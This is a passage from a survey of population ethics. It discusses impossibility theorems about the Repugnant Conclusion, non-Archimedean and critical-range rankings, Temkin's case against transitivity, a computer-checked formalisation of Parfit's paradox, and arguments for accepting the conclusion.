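General Non-Extreme Priority works in the same way. Suppose that a thousand people rising from very low to very high welfare can always make up for one person's loss of one level. A person who falls from 3 to −100 loses 103 levels, so 103,000 people rising that far would make up for the fall. If a million people fell from 3 to −100, 103 billion people rising would make up for it.

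Other people's welfare changes at every round, so the number that suffices must not depend on who else exists. Thomas points out that some of Arrhenius's informal statements of the condition allow this dependence, and that the proofs then fail.

### The proof and Thomas's correction

Thomas reconstructs all six of Arrhenius's theorems in twelve pages. He derives a version of the Repugnant Conclusion from the other conditions, whereas Arrhenius lists a condition against the Repugnant Conclusion and then derives a contradiction. The main part of the 2011 argument goes roughly like this:

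1. Start with a background group at 3 and add any number of people at 100.
2. Let some of the background group fall to a terrible level, and raise the rest of it to 100. If the group is large enough, the result is at least as good, by General Non-Extreme Priority.
3. Replace the people with terrible lives by an enormous number of people at 1. If step 2 used the right number and level of terrible lives, this is at least as good, by Weak Non-Sadism.
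4. Bring everyone at 100 down to 2 so that enough of the people at 1 can rise to 2. This is at least as good, by Non-Elitism.
5. Raise everyone to 3. This is better, by Egalitarian Dominance.

The last population is better than the first. Each contains a group at 3 the size of the background group, to which the first adds excellent lives and the last adds more lives at 3. So, given that background, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any number of excellent ones.

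Applying General Non-Extreme Priority again leads to something like the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Some people fall from 3 to a terrible level, and others rise from 3 to 100 to compensate. The people who rise become part of the background in the new comparison.

Thomas found a mistake here. The number of people who must rise depends on how many fall and how far, so the background depends on the terrible lives. But in Weak Quality Addition the background is fixed first, and the number and level of the terrible lives can depend on it. In one of his lemmas, Arrhenius chooses terrible lives to suit a given background and then applies the condition to a larger background that also includes the people who have risen. The condition allows different terrible lives for that larger background, so the contradiction does not follow.

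Thomas proves a slightly weaker conclusion from the other four conditions. For any number of terrible lives at any negative level, there is some background to which it is better to add those lives, along with enough lives barely worth living, than to add any given number of excellent lives. Contradicting this conclusion requires a stronger version of Weak Quality Addition, in which a single number and level of terrible lives works for every background.

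The repair gives up little, since people who accept the original condition probably do so because they think that, for example, a million lives of torture are too many no matter who else exists. Thomas finds his own conclusion almost as repugnant as the one Arrhenius wanted to derive.

Arrhenius draws a more drastic lesson from this theorem than from the 2000 theorem. If a justified moral theory has to fit all our considered beliefs, it seems that no moral theory can be justified. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) thinks such results should not make people distrust moral intuitions in general, the way a contradiction between "1 + 1 = 2" and "2 + 2 = 4" would make them distrust their arithmetic. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, the claims that each ticket will lose cannot all be true, but each is almost certainly true. One belief in an inconsistent set may also be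 less compelling than the rest and have different support, so a person can reject it without doubting the others. For instance, Egalitarian Dominance is much harder to doubt than Weak Quality Addition, which people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion may be willing to drop.

### Whether welfare comes in small steps

The lemmas work only if a finite number of small steps connects an excellent life with a life barely worth living. Arrhenius assumes Discreteness, the condition that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two. He can then replace "slightly higher" in his conditions with "one level higher".

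He finds Discreteness more likely than Denseness, on which there is always another welfare level between any two. He doubts that lives can differ in ever finer degrees. But he thinks the choice between the two assumptions does not matter. For example, if welfare levels were like the real numbers, one could run the proof using only the levels that are multiples of one thousandth.

Carlson replies that neither argument establishes what Arrhenius needs. Suppose the possible levels are all the real numbers below 0 or above 10. There is another level between any two, but any sequence of levels that runs from below 0 to above 10 still contains a gap of more than 10.

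The doubt about ever finer differences supports only the claim that each level has a next one above it, which does not make the number of levels between two lives finite. Carlson's example uses ordered pairs of whole numbers, ranked by the first number and, if the first numbers are equal, by the second. The next level above (1, 1) is (1, 2), but infinitely many levels lie between (1, 1) and (2, 1), including (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and so on.

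### Welfare as an ordered pair

These pairs can represent a theory of welfare. The first number measures goods of a higher kind, and the second measures lesser pleasures and pains. Any amount of the higher kind contributes more to a life than any amount of the lesser kind. Here are some examples:

| Life | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Excellent | (10, 50) |
| Barely worth living | (0, 1) |
| Slightly negative | (0, −1) |
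| Terrible | (−10, 0) |

Carlson then ranks populations by total welfare, adding up the two numbers separately. Ten excellent lives total (100, 500), and a trillion lives barely worth living total (0, 1,000,000,000,000). The ten are better because 100 is more than 0. One terrible life makes the first number negative, and no number of lives barely worth living can raise it to zero. So the ranking avoids both the Repugnant and the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Carlson calls it non-Archimedean totalism. A quantity is Archimedean if any positive amount of it, added enough times, exceeds any other amount.

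The ranking is complete and transitive, and it meets all five conditions of the 2011 theorem. General Non-Extreme Priority holds because even one person's rise to an excellent life outweighs another's slight loss. Non-Elitism holds because a slight loss affects only the second number, and the gains of the worse-off people are at least as large. The proof fails where that step has to be repeated, because slight losses from (10, 50) lead to (10, 49), (10, 48) and so on, but never to (0, 2).

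Carlson shows that the ranking also meets the conditions of three of Arrhenius's five other theorems. It fails Inequality Aversion, a condition of the remaining two, one of which is the four-condition theorem. For example, the ranking places a population with ten people at (10, 50) and any number at (0, 1) above a population of the same total size with everyone at (0, 2).

He does not think this counts against the ranking. If the only difference between the middle and low levels is one extra second of mild pleasure, Inequality Aversion implies that giving that second to enough people is at least as good as giving a great many people the best lives imaginable. He adds that the condition's name is misleading, since the total view satisfies it while giving no weight to inequality. Carlson credits this observation to Thomas, whose *Some possibilities in population axiology* (2018) likewise criticises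 theorems that rely on a "supposedly egalitarian condition". Arrhenius grants that Inequality Aversion is debatable. He defends it by deriving it from Non-Elitism, but that derivation needs the small steps.

Parfit had a similar idea about welfare. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986, he compares a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity, an endless life with nothing bad in it and nothing good but muzak and potatoes. Each day of the Drab Eternity would have some value for him, and that value would never decline, yet he thinks no length of such a life could be as good for him as the century.

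Parfit applied this to populations in a view he called perfectionism. On this view, a change that takes away one of the best things in life makes things worse, even if it brings a greater total benefit to the people it affects. The best things disappear on the way from A to Z. In his example, people lose Mozart's music first and end up with muzak. So at some point in the series, the next population is worse than the one before it, however large it is.

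Carlson admits that any theory is crude if it ranks the smallest amount of one good above any amount of another. He sketches a more plausible one, on which an excellent life needs most of the things that make life good, such as friendship, knowledge, freedom and the appreciation of beauty. A life with only one or two of these goods can always improve a little by gaining more of them, but it can never become excellent that way. It has to gain a new kind of good, and he thinks that such a gain cannot be arbitrarily small.

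He also asks what follows if the small steps do exist. One life could contain only a second of mild pleasure, the next two seconds, and so on. If each second adds the same amount of value, a long enough life of nothing but mild pleasure is at least as good as the best life anyone can imagine. Many people would find that as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

### How much one small step can matter

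The trouble with such theories is that the great difference between higher and lesser goods has to appear at some step. If seconds of mild pain are added to an excellent life one at a time, each seems to make little difference, but enough of them would make the life worse than one barely worth living. On the ordered-pair theory, one of those seconds must lower the first number, and no amount of lesser pleasure could make up for that second.

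Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, constructs a similar series from lives that contain only pain. The first life is long and agonising, and the last takes one second and barely hurts. Each differs from the next only in being half a second longer or slightly more intense. Suppose enough lives like the first are worse than any number like the last, and unaffected people make no difference to which population is better. Then there must be a point in the series where even ten billion lives of one kind are not worse than a single life of the slightly harsher kind before it, which Baker finds unbelievable.

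One could give up the claim about bad lives and still hold that enough excellent lives are better than any number barely worth living. Baker argues that this also has a troubling consequence. For any number of agonising lives, some number of mildly bad lives would then be worse. Suppose that enough lives barely worth living can make up for the mildly bad ones. Since some fixed number of excellent lives is better than any number of lives barely worth living, that same number would make up for any number of agonising lives. For example, a million blissful lives might make up for a trillion agonising ones, or any larger number.

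Carlson replied that an earlier argument of this kind, from Arrhenius, begs the question, because believers in higher goods deny that a finite series of marginal differences connects the higher goods with the lower. The reply is logically fair, but it does not make it easier to say where the large difference occurs. Carlson's own example of friendship does not settle this, because a friendship can fade gradually, even though a life with a friend differs a great deal from a life without one.

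As Thornley puts the objection in *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology*, rankings of Carlson's kind imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations are incomparable. He then argues that Archimedean rankings face a similar dilemma, so the objection gives little reason to prefer them.

The argument from small steps may also prove too much, because it resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in population ethics*, argues that some of the impossibility theorems have little more force than such puzzles. He suggests that vagueness about what is better might solve the problem or at least make it less serious.

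Risk makes it harder to escape the theorems by denying that welfare comes in small steps. In his 2021 paper *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley points out that every choice affecting population could lead to more than one outcome, so people in practice have to rank gambles over populations. He proves versions of Arrhenius's theorems for these gambles without assuming small steps in welfare.

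Probability can provide small steps where welfare does not. Even if no life is only slightly worse than an excellent one, a 99.9% chance of an excellent life is very close to certainty, and a 99.8% chance is close to that. If we extend Carlson's ranking by taking the expected value of each number, it would rank a one-in-a-trillion chance of one more excellent life above a guaranteed small pleasure for any number of people.

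### What Sakamoto's ranking gives up

Sakamoto measures welfare by real numbers, which excludes ordered pairs. His ranking, which adds a geometric mean to a bounded function, avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. It breaks General Non-Extreme Priority for the same reason it breaks the weaker condition in the 2000 theorem.

It also violates Dominance Addition. In the simple version described earlier, if ten people at 100 all rise to 101 and ten people at 1 join them, the value drops from about 101 to about 11.

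Sakamoto proves that any ranking that avoids both conclusions and meets three other conditions must violate a relative of Dominance Addition. This relative says that, in any population where everyone has positive welfare, some improvement in their lives would be large enough to make up for adding one person at the neutral level. The first of the three conditions is continuity, which means that tiny changes in welfare never cause a sudden reversal in the ranking. The second is that sharing the same total welfare equally never makes a population worse. The third is that, if two populations are the same size and everyone within each has the same welfare, the one with higher welfare is better.

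The reason is that, if the ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, adding one person just above neutral is at least as good as adding a million people just below it, and adding a million people just above neutral is at least as good as adding one person just below it. As all these levels approach neutral, continuity implies that adding one neutral person is exactly as good as adding a million.

If raising ten people from 100 to 1,000 makes up for adding one neutral person, it also makes up for adding a million. Sharing the total welfare equally then gives everyone about 0.01, and it would be better for them all to be at 1. So about a million people at 1 are better than ten people at 100. With more neutral people, the final level can be as low as one likes. The proof does not assume completeness.

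Dropping continuity instead allows a ranking to satisfy the condition about the neutral person. Sakamoto's example ranks populations first by the people at or below neutral and uses everyone else only to break ties. But this means one slightly negative life outweighs any amount of happiness, so the ranking violates General Non-Extreme Priority as well.

A stronger ban on sadistic conclusions requires that, if one population is better than another, adding the better one to a third population is never worse than adding the other. He also proves that this ban, together with continuity and the principle that a gain for someone at nobody's expense is an improvement, makes unaffected people irrelevant to the comparison, as Blackorby and colleagues want.

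If adding someone at some level *c* makes no difference to the value of even one population, then adding people at *c* makes no difference to the value of any population. We can therefore add any number of people at *c* and share the total welfare equally, so enough people just above *c* are better than any given population. This is close to the Repugnant Conclusion when *c* is low. A high *c* causes trouble with lives just below it. With *c* at 50, for example, one person at 50 is better than ten billion people at 49.

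## Giving up a complete or transitive ranking

Every argument so far assumes that "better than" is transitive, and some also assume that the ranking is complete. Someone who finds the judgments about populations more convincing than these assumptions can keep the judgments and give up transitivity or completeness.

### Temkin's case against transitivity

Temkin (1987), in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, argued that different factors can matter in different comparisons. A+ and B have the same number of people, but half of the people in A+ are much worse off than the rest, so inequality counts against A+ when we compare it with B. When we compare A+ with A, the inequality exists only because there are extra people with lives worth living, at nobody's expense, and Temkin does not find that kind of inequality regrettable. If he is right, A can be better than B, and B better than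 A+, without A+ being worse than A.

A principle from his later work gives all three verdicts. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes a "Narrow Person-Affecting View", which is mainly concerned with people who will exist whatever one chooses. It ignores people whose existence depends on the choice, unless they end up worse off than they would have been in another available outcome. Suppose that the ten people in A also live in A+ and B, and that the same ten extra people live in A+ and B:

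| Comparison | Who exists either way | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | The original ten, at 100 in both | A+ is not worse, because nobody loses |
| A+ and B | All twenty | B is better, because ten people lose 20 each and ten worse-off people gain 30 each |
| A and B | The original ten, who fall from 100 to 80 | B is worse, because the extra lives do not make up for the loss |

This explanation works only if the original ten people exist in both A and B. If B contained twenty strangers, nobody in A would be worse off in B, and the view would give no reason to prefer A. Temkin also admits that the view is implausible in cases like the woman who should wait a few months before conceiving. He relies on it for some comparisons and not for others, which fits his general position but makes it harder to test.

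In an example of his own, ten billion people live at level 1,000. They could rise to 1,100 while another ten billion people come into existence at 800, which seems better. Or they could fall to 800 while the same newcomers live at 1,100, which seems worse. By transitivity, the first outcome should be better than the second. But compared directly, the two outcomes seem equally good, because the same twenty billion people exist in both, half at 1,100 and half at 800.

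Temkin traces the dispute to two views of goodness. On the first, how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains, so each outcome could have a score. Transitivity then follows, because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. On the second, which he calls the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter for judging an outcome can depend on which alternative it is compared with. A+ then has no single score, and there is no reason to expect transitivity.

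Temkin also has an argument that does not concern population size. Most people think that a slightly more intense pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. They also think that a very long life with sixteen mosquito bites a month is better than an equally long one with fifteen bites a month and two years of torture. But a series of slightly milder and much longer pains leads from the torture to the extra bite. If "better than" is transitive and each step makes things worse, the life with the torture is better than the life with the extra bite. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked at his lectures gave the usual answer to each question. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that the conflict is not limited to philosophers. The series has the same structure as the small steps discussed earlier, so anyone who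 suspects that those are a puzzle about heaps can suspect the same of this one.

### The meaning of "better" and the money pump

Broome holds that "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean, just as "taller than" is. Temkin reports that Parfit, Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon once thought so too. If they were right, Temkin's position would be a misuse of language.

Temkin accepts that people can use the words that way, but he says there is another use, on which A is better than B if, from an impartial standpoint, there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to that comparison. Whether this relation is transitive depends on what is relevant to each comparison, and no definition can settle that. This reply seems fair, but someone could still keep transitivity by saying that "A+ when the alternative is A" and "A+ when the alternative is B" are two different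 items, so that Parfit's judgments do not form a chain. Temkin discusses such moves and thinks they bring much the same practical difficulties as giving up transitivity.

Giving up transitivity would undermine an ordinary way of making decisions. A person choosing between seven cars can compare two, discard the worse one, compare the winner with the next, and finish after six comparisons. This method is sensible only if no discarded car could be better than the final winner, which transitivity guarantees.

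The related money-pump argument applies to preferences. Suppose a planner prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, and has a plan that leads to A. The planner would pay a small fee to switch to A+, another to switch to B, and a third to switch back to A. The planner would then have the original plan again but would have lost all three fees.

Parfit's original judgments do not quite create this cycle, because he claims only that A+ is not worse than A. In the version where the original people are better off in A+ than in A, A+ is better than A, so anyone who still thinks that A is better than B is left with a full cycle.

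A planner who sees all three offers coming can refuse the first. Dougherty calls this the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and modifies the case to block it with dominance reasoning, which roughly means choosing an option that does better however other things turn out. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy doubts that exploitation reveals what is wrong with cyclic preferences, because people with such preferences can avoid being exploited. He argues that the same objection applies to newer versions of the pump that do not spread the trades over time.

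Even a successful money pump would show only what it is rational to prefer. It would support a conclusion about which populations are better only if it is rational to prefer whatever is better. A more direct worry arises without a money pump. If the planner can choose any of the three populations in the full cycle, each is worse than one of the others, so there is no best option and the advice to choose it is useless. Parfit's original trio is less troublesome because A is not worse than either alternative.

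Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now says that his earlier claims were too strong and that he has found a series of impossibility arguments in which transitivity is one premise among several. He compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several precious balls but can't bear to drop any.

Giving up transitivity blocks all the proofs described so far, including the theorems by Huemer and Arrhenius that do not assume completeness. But it would also block almost any other argument that relies on a chain of comparisons, including ones nobody wants to give up, such as the earlier inference about ten people at 90, 80 and 70. A defender of Temkin has to say which of these arguments still work. The Essentially Comparative View suggests that they work when the same factors matter in every comparison, but it is often hard to tell whether they do.

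### A computer check of the paradox

Transitivity can be weakened instead of rejected entirely. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, tested several weaker conditions by encoding Parfit's paradox in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs. They used one of its tools to search for contradictions and another to search for small models, which are arrangements of possible worlds in which all the judgments are true.

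They define "better" in terms of permission. Something is obligatory in a situation if it holds in all the best worlds where that situation obtains. Given that A or B obtains, "A is at least as good as B" means that A is permitted, and "A is better than B" means that A is permitted and B is forbidden. There are therefore two relations, one between statements such as "population A exists" and one between the possible worlds that make those statements true. The conditions they tested apply to the relation between worlds.

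They encoded the judgments as "A is better than B", "A+ is at least as good as A" and "B is better than A+". Parfit said only that A+ is not worse than A, which is a weaker claim when the ranking is incomplete. How much this difference matters depends on what "best" means, and they tried three rules. The first counts a world as best if it is at least as good as every alternative. The second counts it as best if it is not worse than any alternative. The third, from the philosopher David Lewis, also works when every world has a better one.

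| Condition on the ranking of worlds | At least as good as all | Not worse than any | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Acyclicity | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | consistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | consistent |
| Interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Transitivity | inconsistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | inconsistent |
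| Transitivity and completeness | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

Acyclicity only forbids a series of worlds, each better than the last, from leading back to its starting point. Quasi-transitivity requires "better than" to be transitive but does not require this of "equally good". An interval order is a complete ranking that also allows "equally good" to be intransitive, as when two differences are each too small to notice but are noticeable together.

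Parent and Benzmüller recommend acyclicity and quasi-transitivity as less drastic alternatives to rejecting transitivity altogether. With only three worlds, acyclicity allows the judgements they want to hold together: A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is exactly as good as A. No series of improvements leads back to its start, because A+ and A are equally good.

Quasi-transitivity is less promising. If each population corresponds to exactly one world, Parfit's own derivation still works, because it only needs "better than" to be transitive. The computer found a consistent four-world model, but such a model requires at least one of the descriptions "A", "A+" and "B" to be true in more than one world. In population ethics, each population normally has exact numbers and welfare levels, and other things are equal, so there is little room for such variation. Their summary also says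 that quasi-transitivity works under every rule, although their results show that it fails in finite models when "best" means "not worse than any".

The exception for infinitely many worlds is also strange. After the computer had confirmed the contradiction for up to seven worlds, Parent and Benzmüller proved by hand that the exception requires an endless series of worlds containing B, each better than the one before. A ranking based only on welfare has no such series, because B's welfare is the same in all of them. Parent and Benzmüller also call the option questionable because, if every world has a better one, there are no best worlds. Every statement is then trivially true in all the best worlds, so everything becomes obligatory.

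These objections don't defeat acyclicity, but acyclicity rules out the full cycle that arises when the original people gain. So a weaker form of transitivity can make Parfit's original three judgments consistent, but it doesn't help much against Huemer's argument.

### Parfit's imprecision

Giving up completeness while keeping transitivity can't reconcile the three original judgments, because the contradiction between them doesn't depend on a complete ranking. But it might stop the descent to Z, as Parfit eventually hoped.

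In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) asks whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Scientists can be compared with composers, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, but it is hard to believe that Einstein and Bach were exactly equal. Parfit says they may be "imprecisely equally great", meaning that neither was greater, and that Bach might still not have been greater than Einstein even if he had been slightly greater than he was. He thinks many outcomes are related in this way, and that the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts.

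If comparisons are imprecise, the great difference between excellent and poor lives can build up over a series of small steps without appearing at any single step. Parfit imagines people who stop developing at age 12, others who stop at 11, and so on down to babies. He suggests that enough of the best adult lives are better than any number of lives with only a baby's pleasures. He does not have to claim this superiority for any neighbouring pair in the series, because "not better than" need not be transitive when comparisons are imprecise.

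The same idea blocks the argument that a slightly worse-off population is always better if it is large enough. Parfit says that such a population is at most imprecisely as good as the better-off one. Each population in the sequence from A to Z may be imprecisely as good as the one before it, but Z can still be worse than A.

His hardest case combines small steps with gains for the original people. For a population A of ten, the figures would be:

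- **A:** ten people at 100.
- **Raised A Plus:** ten people at 101 and ten million at 95.
- **B:** all 10,000,010 people at 99.

Parfit accepts that Raised A Plus is better than A. If B were better than Raised A Plus, it would also be better than A, and repeating the argument would lead to Z. He therefore denies that B is better than Raised A Plus. The best things in life are slightly worse in B, and he claims that this makes B and Raised A Plus imprecisely equal, even though ten people lose 2 each and ten million gain 4 each. He admits that this claim is not plausible in itself, but argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is even less plausible, and that an argument fails if denying one of its premises is easier to believe than its conclusion.

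Parfit's position is easier to defend when the loss of quality is large. Suppose the original people rise from 100 to 200 while a million times as many others live at 1, and everyone then moves to 2. This last change raises total welfare and removes the inequality, but lives at 2 lack all the best things, so the equal population is worse by Parfit's perfectionist standard. He considers the view that people ought to bring about the equal population anyway if the only alternative is the unequal one, because so many would gain. On that view, an act can be right even if it makes things worse.

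### Arrhenius's objections to imprecision

Parfit first proposed that populations are imprecisely comparable because they differ in size. Arrhenius (2016) examined that proposal in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*. The proposal could not have helped with the step from Raised A Plus to B, because those populations are the same size. In conversation, Arrhenius had urged Parfit to base the imprecision on a conflict between values, and Parfit did so at the last minute. The same issue of the journal *Theoria* therefore contained Arrhenius's criticism of the old proposal and Parfit's defence of the new one.

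Arrhenius later objected to the new proposal as well. In the move from Raised A Plus to B, the best things in life get slightly worse for ten people, but they may get better for the ten million who rise from 95 to 99. A few people then lose a little quality while many gain more, so it isn't clear that quality conflicts with anything. Alternatively, the best things may be the same in both populations, with only the pains distributed differently, in which case no quality is lost.

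A life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living. This is a problem for Parfit if he answers that the best things must disappear somewhere before Z. In a version of Z that he calls Roller-Coaster Z, everyone enjoys things as good as anything in A but also suffers so much that their lives are barely worth living. For example, someone might have sixty splendid years followed by twenty horrible ones. Moving from A to this Z involves no loss of the best things, so Parfit's explanation doesn't apply.

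Parfit set this version aside. Arrhenius shows that he could not stably accept the Repugnant Conclusion for Roller-Coaster Z while rejecting it for the drab Z of muzak and potatoes. Suppose that a Roller-Coaster Z with everyone at welfare level 1 is better than A. By Egalitarian Dominance, a drab population of the same size with everyone at level 2 is better than Roller-Coaster Z, so by transitivity it is also better than A. Avoiding this result would require denying that any drab life barely worth living could be better than a roller-coaster life barely worth living.

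His other objection relies on Non-Elitism, the principle that a slight loss to one of the best-off people is acceptable if enough worse-off people gain at least as much. One person's gain of a unit may imprecisely balance another's loss of a unit. But if a thousand, a million or a trillion people gain, their gains should at some point outweigh the loss despite the imprecision. Parfit needs the imprecision to remain however many people gain.

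If Parfit is right, he can escape the four-condition theorem by rejecting Inequality Aversion and the 2011 theorem by rejecting Non-Elitism, while keeping Dominance Addition and the belief that A is better than Z. But both rejected conditions concern populations of the same size, where most people are confident that helping enough of the worse off is an improvement. Rejecting them seems hard to accept, and Arrhenius notes that even if it is easier to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, some other way out might be easier still.

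### Critical ranges and parity

Another proposal allows incomparability only between populations of different sizes. It replaces the single critical level *c* of critical-level utilitarianism with a range, say every level from 0 to 10. One population is at least as good as another if and only if its critical-level value is at least as high for every *c* in the range. Adding someone at welfare level 50 then makes the population better, and adding someone at −5 makes it worse, but adding someone at 5 produces a population that is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the original.

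Here are the populations from the worked example of Ng's proof. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because the values change at a steady rate between them.

| Population | Value at *c* = 0 | Value at *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| A+: 10 people at 100 and 2,000 at 0.5 | 2,000 | −18,100 |
| Z: 2,010 people at 1 | 2,010 | −18,090 |

A+ has a higher value than A at one end of the range of critical levels and a lower value at the other, so the two are incomparable. Z is better than A+ by 10 at every critical level. But Z and A are incomparable, so it doesn't follow that Z is better than A. Adding more people at 1 to Z doesn't change this, because each one lowers Z's value at *c* = 10.

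This ranking satisfies both of Ng's principles and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also meets all six conditions of Arrhenius's 2000 theorem, as he stated them, which is possible only because it is incomplete. It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion too, but only narrowly. Adding one person at −20 and adding a hundred people at 9 are incomparable, although most people would think adding the hundred is clearly better.

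But A is not better than Z either, so the ranking is compatible with the four-condition theorem only because it violates the Quality condition. It also violates two conditions of the 2011 theorem, Weak Quality Addition and Weak Non-Sadism.

Raising the bottom of the range from 0 to 2 gives Z a lower value than A at every level, so A is better. But adding 2,000 people at 0.5 to A now makes it definitely worse, and worse than adding one person at −20 would. The view again implies the Sadistic Conclusion, and it also violates Dominance Addition.

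The top of the range matters too. If it is set at level 10, then 901 people at level 11 are better than ten people at level 100. Parfit grants that this result is much less repugnant if lives just above the range are reasonably good, as Broome supposes. But the range must then be wide, which makes a great many additions incomparable.

Parfit also objects to views on which lives within the range have no value either way. On these views, it would be no worse if people who could have had nearly good lives had lives barely worth living instead. He calls this the Callous Conclusion. The ranking in the table treats adding a life within the range as incomparable rather than counting it as zero. It avoids the Callous Conclusion because raising someone from 1 to 9 increases the value at every critical level.

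Broome thinks that people who find adding a person neutral most naturally mean that the two outcomes are equally good, and that nothing supports reading them as incomparable. Qizilbash (2007), in *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness*, answers with parity, which the philosopher Ruth Chang had proposed as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two things on a par, such as Einstein and Bach, can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good, so they are "incomparable" only in the technical sense used here. On this account, A and B, or A and Z, can be on a par because the gain in numbers counts in favour of the larger population and the loss in quality counts against it. Qizilbash keeps the transitivity of "at least as good as" and gives up completeness.

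### Greedy neutrality

Broome's main objection to incomparable additions is that their neutrality is "greedy". With a range from 0 to 10, adding certain people is neutral yet affects the goodness or badness of everything else, which one would expect a neutral addition to leave unchanged.

Suppose that a warmer climate reduces the welfare of ten people from 100 to 80 each. The total loss is 200, so the outcome is definitely worse. If the same change also adds a hundred people at 5, the overall change in value is 300 at *c* = 0 and −700 at *c* = 10. The outcome is then no longer worse, even though adding those people was supposed to be neither good nor bad.

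The addition can cancel a gain in the same way. If the ten people rise to 120 instead, the overall change runs from 700 to −300, and the outcome is no longer better. Larger additions cancel larger losses. If the ten people fell from 100 to 1, adding 200 people at 5 would be enough to keep the result from being worse. That is nearly the comparison between A and Z again, so a defender of the range cannot repair greediness as a separate flaw.

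A defender could say that incomparability works like this in ordinary life. If a career as a doctor and a career as a writer are incomparable, a small pay cut for the doctor need not make that career worse than the writer's. This is reasonable for small losses but much less convincing when ten people lose nearly everything they have. Policies that affect population could also lead to incomparable outcomes all the time. A government that wanted to know whether a serious harm was worth preventing might get no answer if the harm also led to enough extra births.

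### Vagueness about the neutral level

Broome prefers to say that there is a single neutral level but its location is vague, just as it is vague how many hairs a person can have and still be bald. Any exact level from 0 to 10 would be an acceptable way to make it precise. Z is better than A if the level is 0 and worse if it is 10, so it is indeterminate which is better. On this view, unlike on Qizilbash's, it is never true that two populations are unequal and neither is better, so the ranking is complete, though nobody can say exactly what it is.

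Treating the critical level as vague does not avoid the theorem of 2000. Each exact level gives a complete and transitive ranking, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion if the level is 0 and the Sadistic Conclusion if it is higher. The correct ranking therefore definitely implies at least one of them, though it may be indeterminate which. This indeterminacy could explain why people find it hard to say which condition is false, but it does not make all six conditions compatible.

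Broome's view does not get rid of greediness either. In the climate example, the outcome is worse on some ways of drawing the line and better on others, so one still can't say that the warming made things worse. Qizilbash defends parity by arguing that, since similar worries arise for Broome's view, they are not a decisive reason to prefer his view to parity.

Qizilbash thinks that a critical range can have vague edges. This is attractive because if the range ended at exactly 10, adding someone at 9.9 would be incomparable with not adding them, while adding someone at 10.1 would be clearly good. Broome has argued that incomparability and vagueness cannot coexist in this way, but Qizilbash does not find the argument decisive. If the edges are vague, it will sometimes be unclear whether an addition is good or incomparable, and a person who wants guidance in those cases is no better off than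 before.

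## The case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Every way of blocking the argument from A to Z so far has required giving up something else that most people believe. Some philosophers conclude that Z is better than A. In *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2002) cites a list of them that includes Ng, Jesper Ryberg and Alastair Norcross, and says it could easily be longer.

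Huemer calls the conclusion one of the few genuine theorems of ethics. His main argument is the proof from benign addition. But a valid proof of something unbelievable may only show that a premise is false, as with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Huemer therefore proposes five signs that one should give up an intuition instead of the argument against it:

- It conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions.
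- Some likely bias would explain why people have it.
- Several independent arguments count against it.
- Little supports it apart from its own appeal.
- The opposite view has a simple explanation.

He thinks the intuition that Z is worse than A shows all five.

### Biases that might favour A

When people compare A with Z, they may imagine living in each and ask which they would prefer. Almost everyone would rather live in A, but that preference ignores how many people get to live in Z. Tännsjö suggests taking into account the chance of not existing. Suppose A has ten billion people at 100 and Z has two trillion at 1. Someone equally likely to be any of the people in Z would have a 1 in 200 chance of living if A came about instead, so their expected welfare would be 0.5 with A and 1 with Z. Ragnar Francén and Niklas Juth objected that such probabilities are arbitrary. The calculation also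 counts never existing as a welfare of 0. On that assumption it always agrees with the total view, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects that view.

Huemer's second suspicion, which he takes from Broome, is that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. They picture a million and a billion in much the same way, so their feelings about an imagined world mostly reflect its average welfare. Since Z's only advantage is its size, people would favour A whether or not size matters.

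People also underestimate how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, though most people guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, slightly good lives are hard to tell from slightly bad ones, so someone asked to picture lives at 2 may picture lives at −1 instead and naturally be appalled by Z.

Parfit (2016) agrees that people sometimes go wrong about large numbers, for example when they underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years. But he denies that this explains the resistance to Z. He thinks most people would believe that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones, and that one can believe this without picturing any particular number. *Intuitions about large number cases* (2013) similarly defends the intuition that torture is worse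 than any number of hangnails, on the grounds that it has decent support that does not require grasping huge numbers. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) considers Huemer's and Broome's arguments along with experimental evidence, including people's diminishing sensitivity to additional deaths, and finds the case for distrusting intuitions about large numbers unconvincing.

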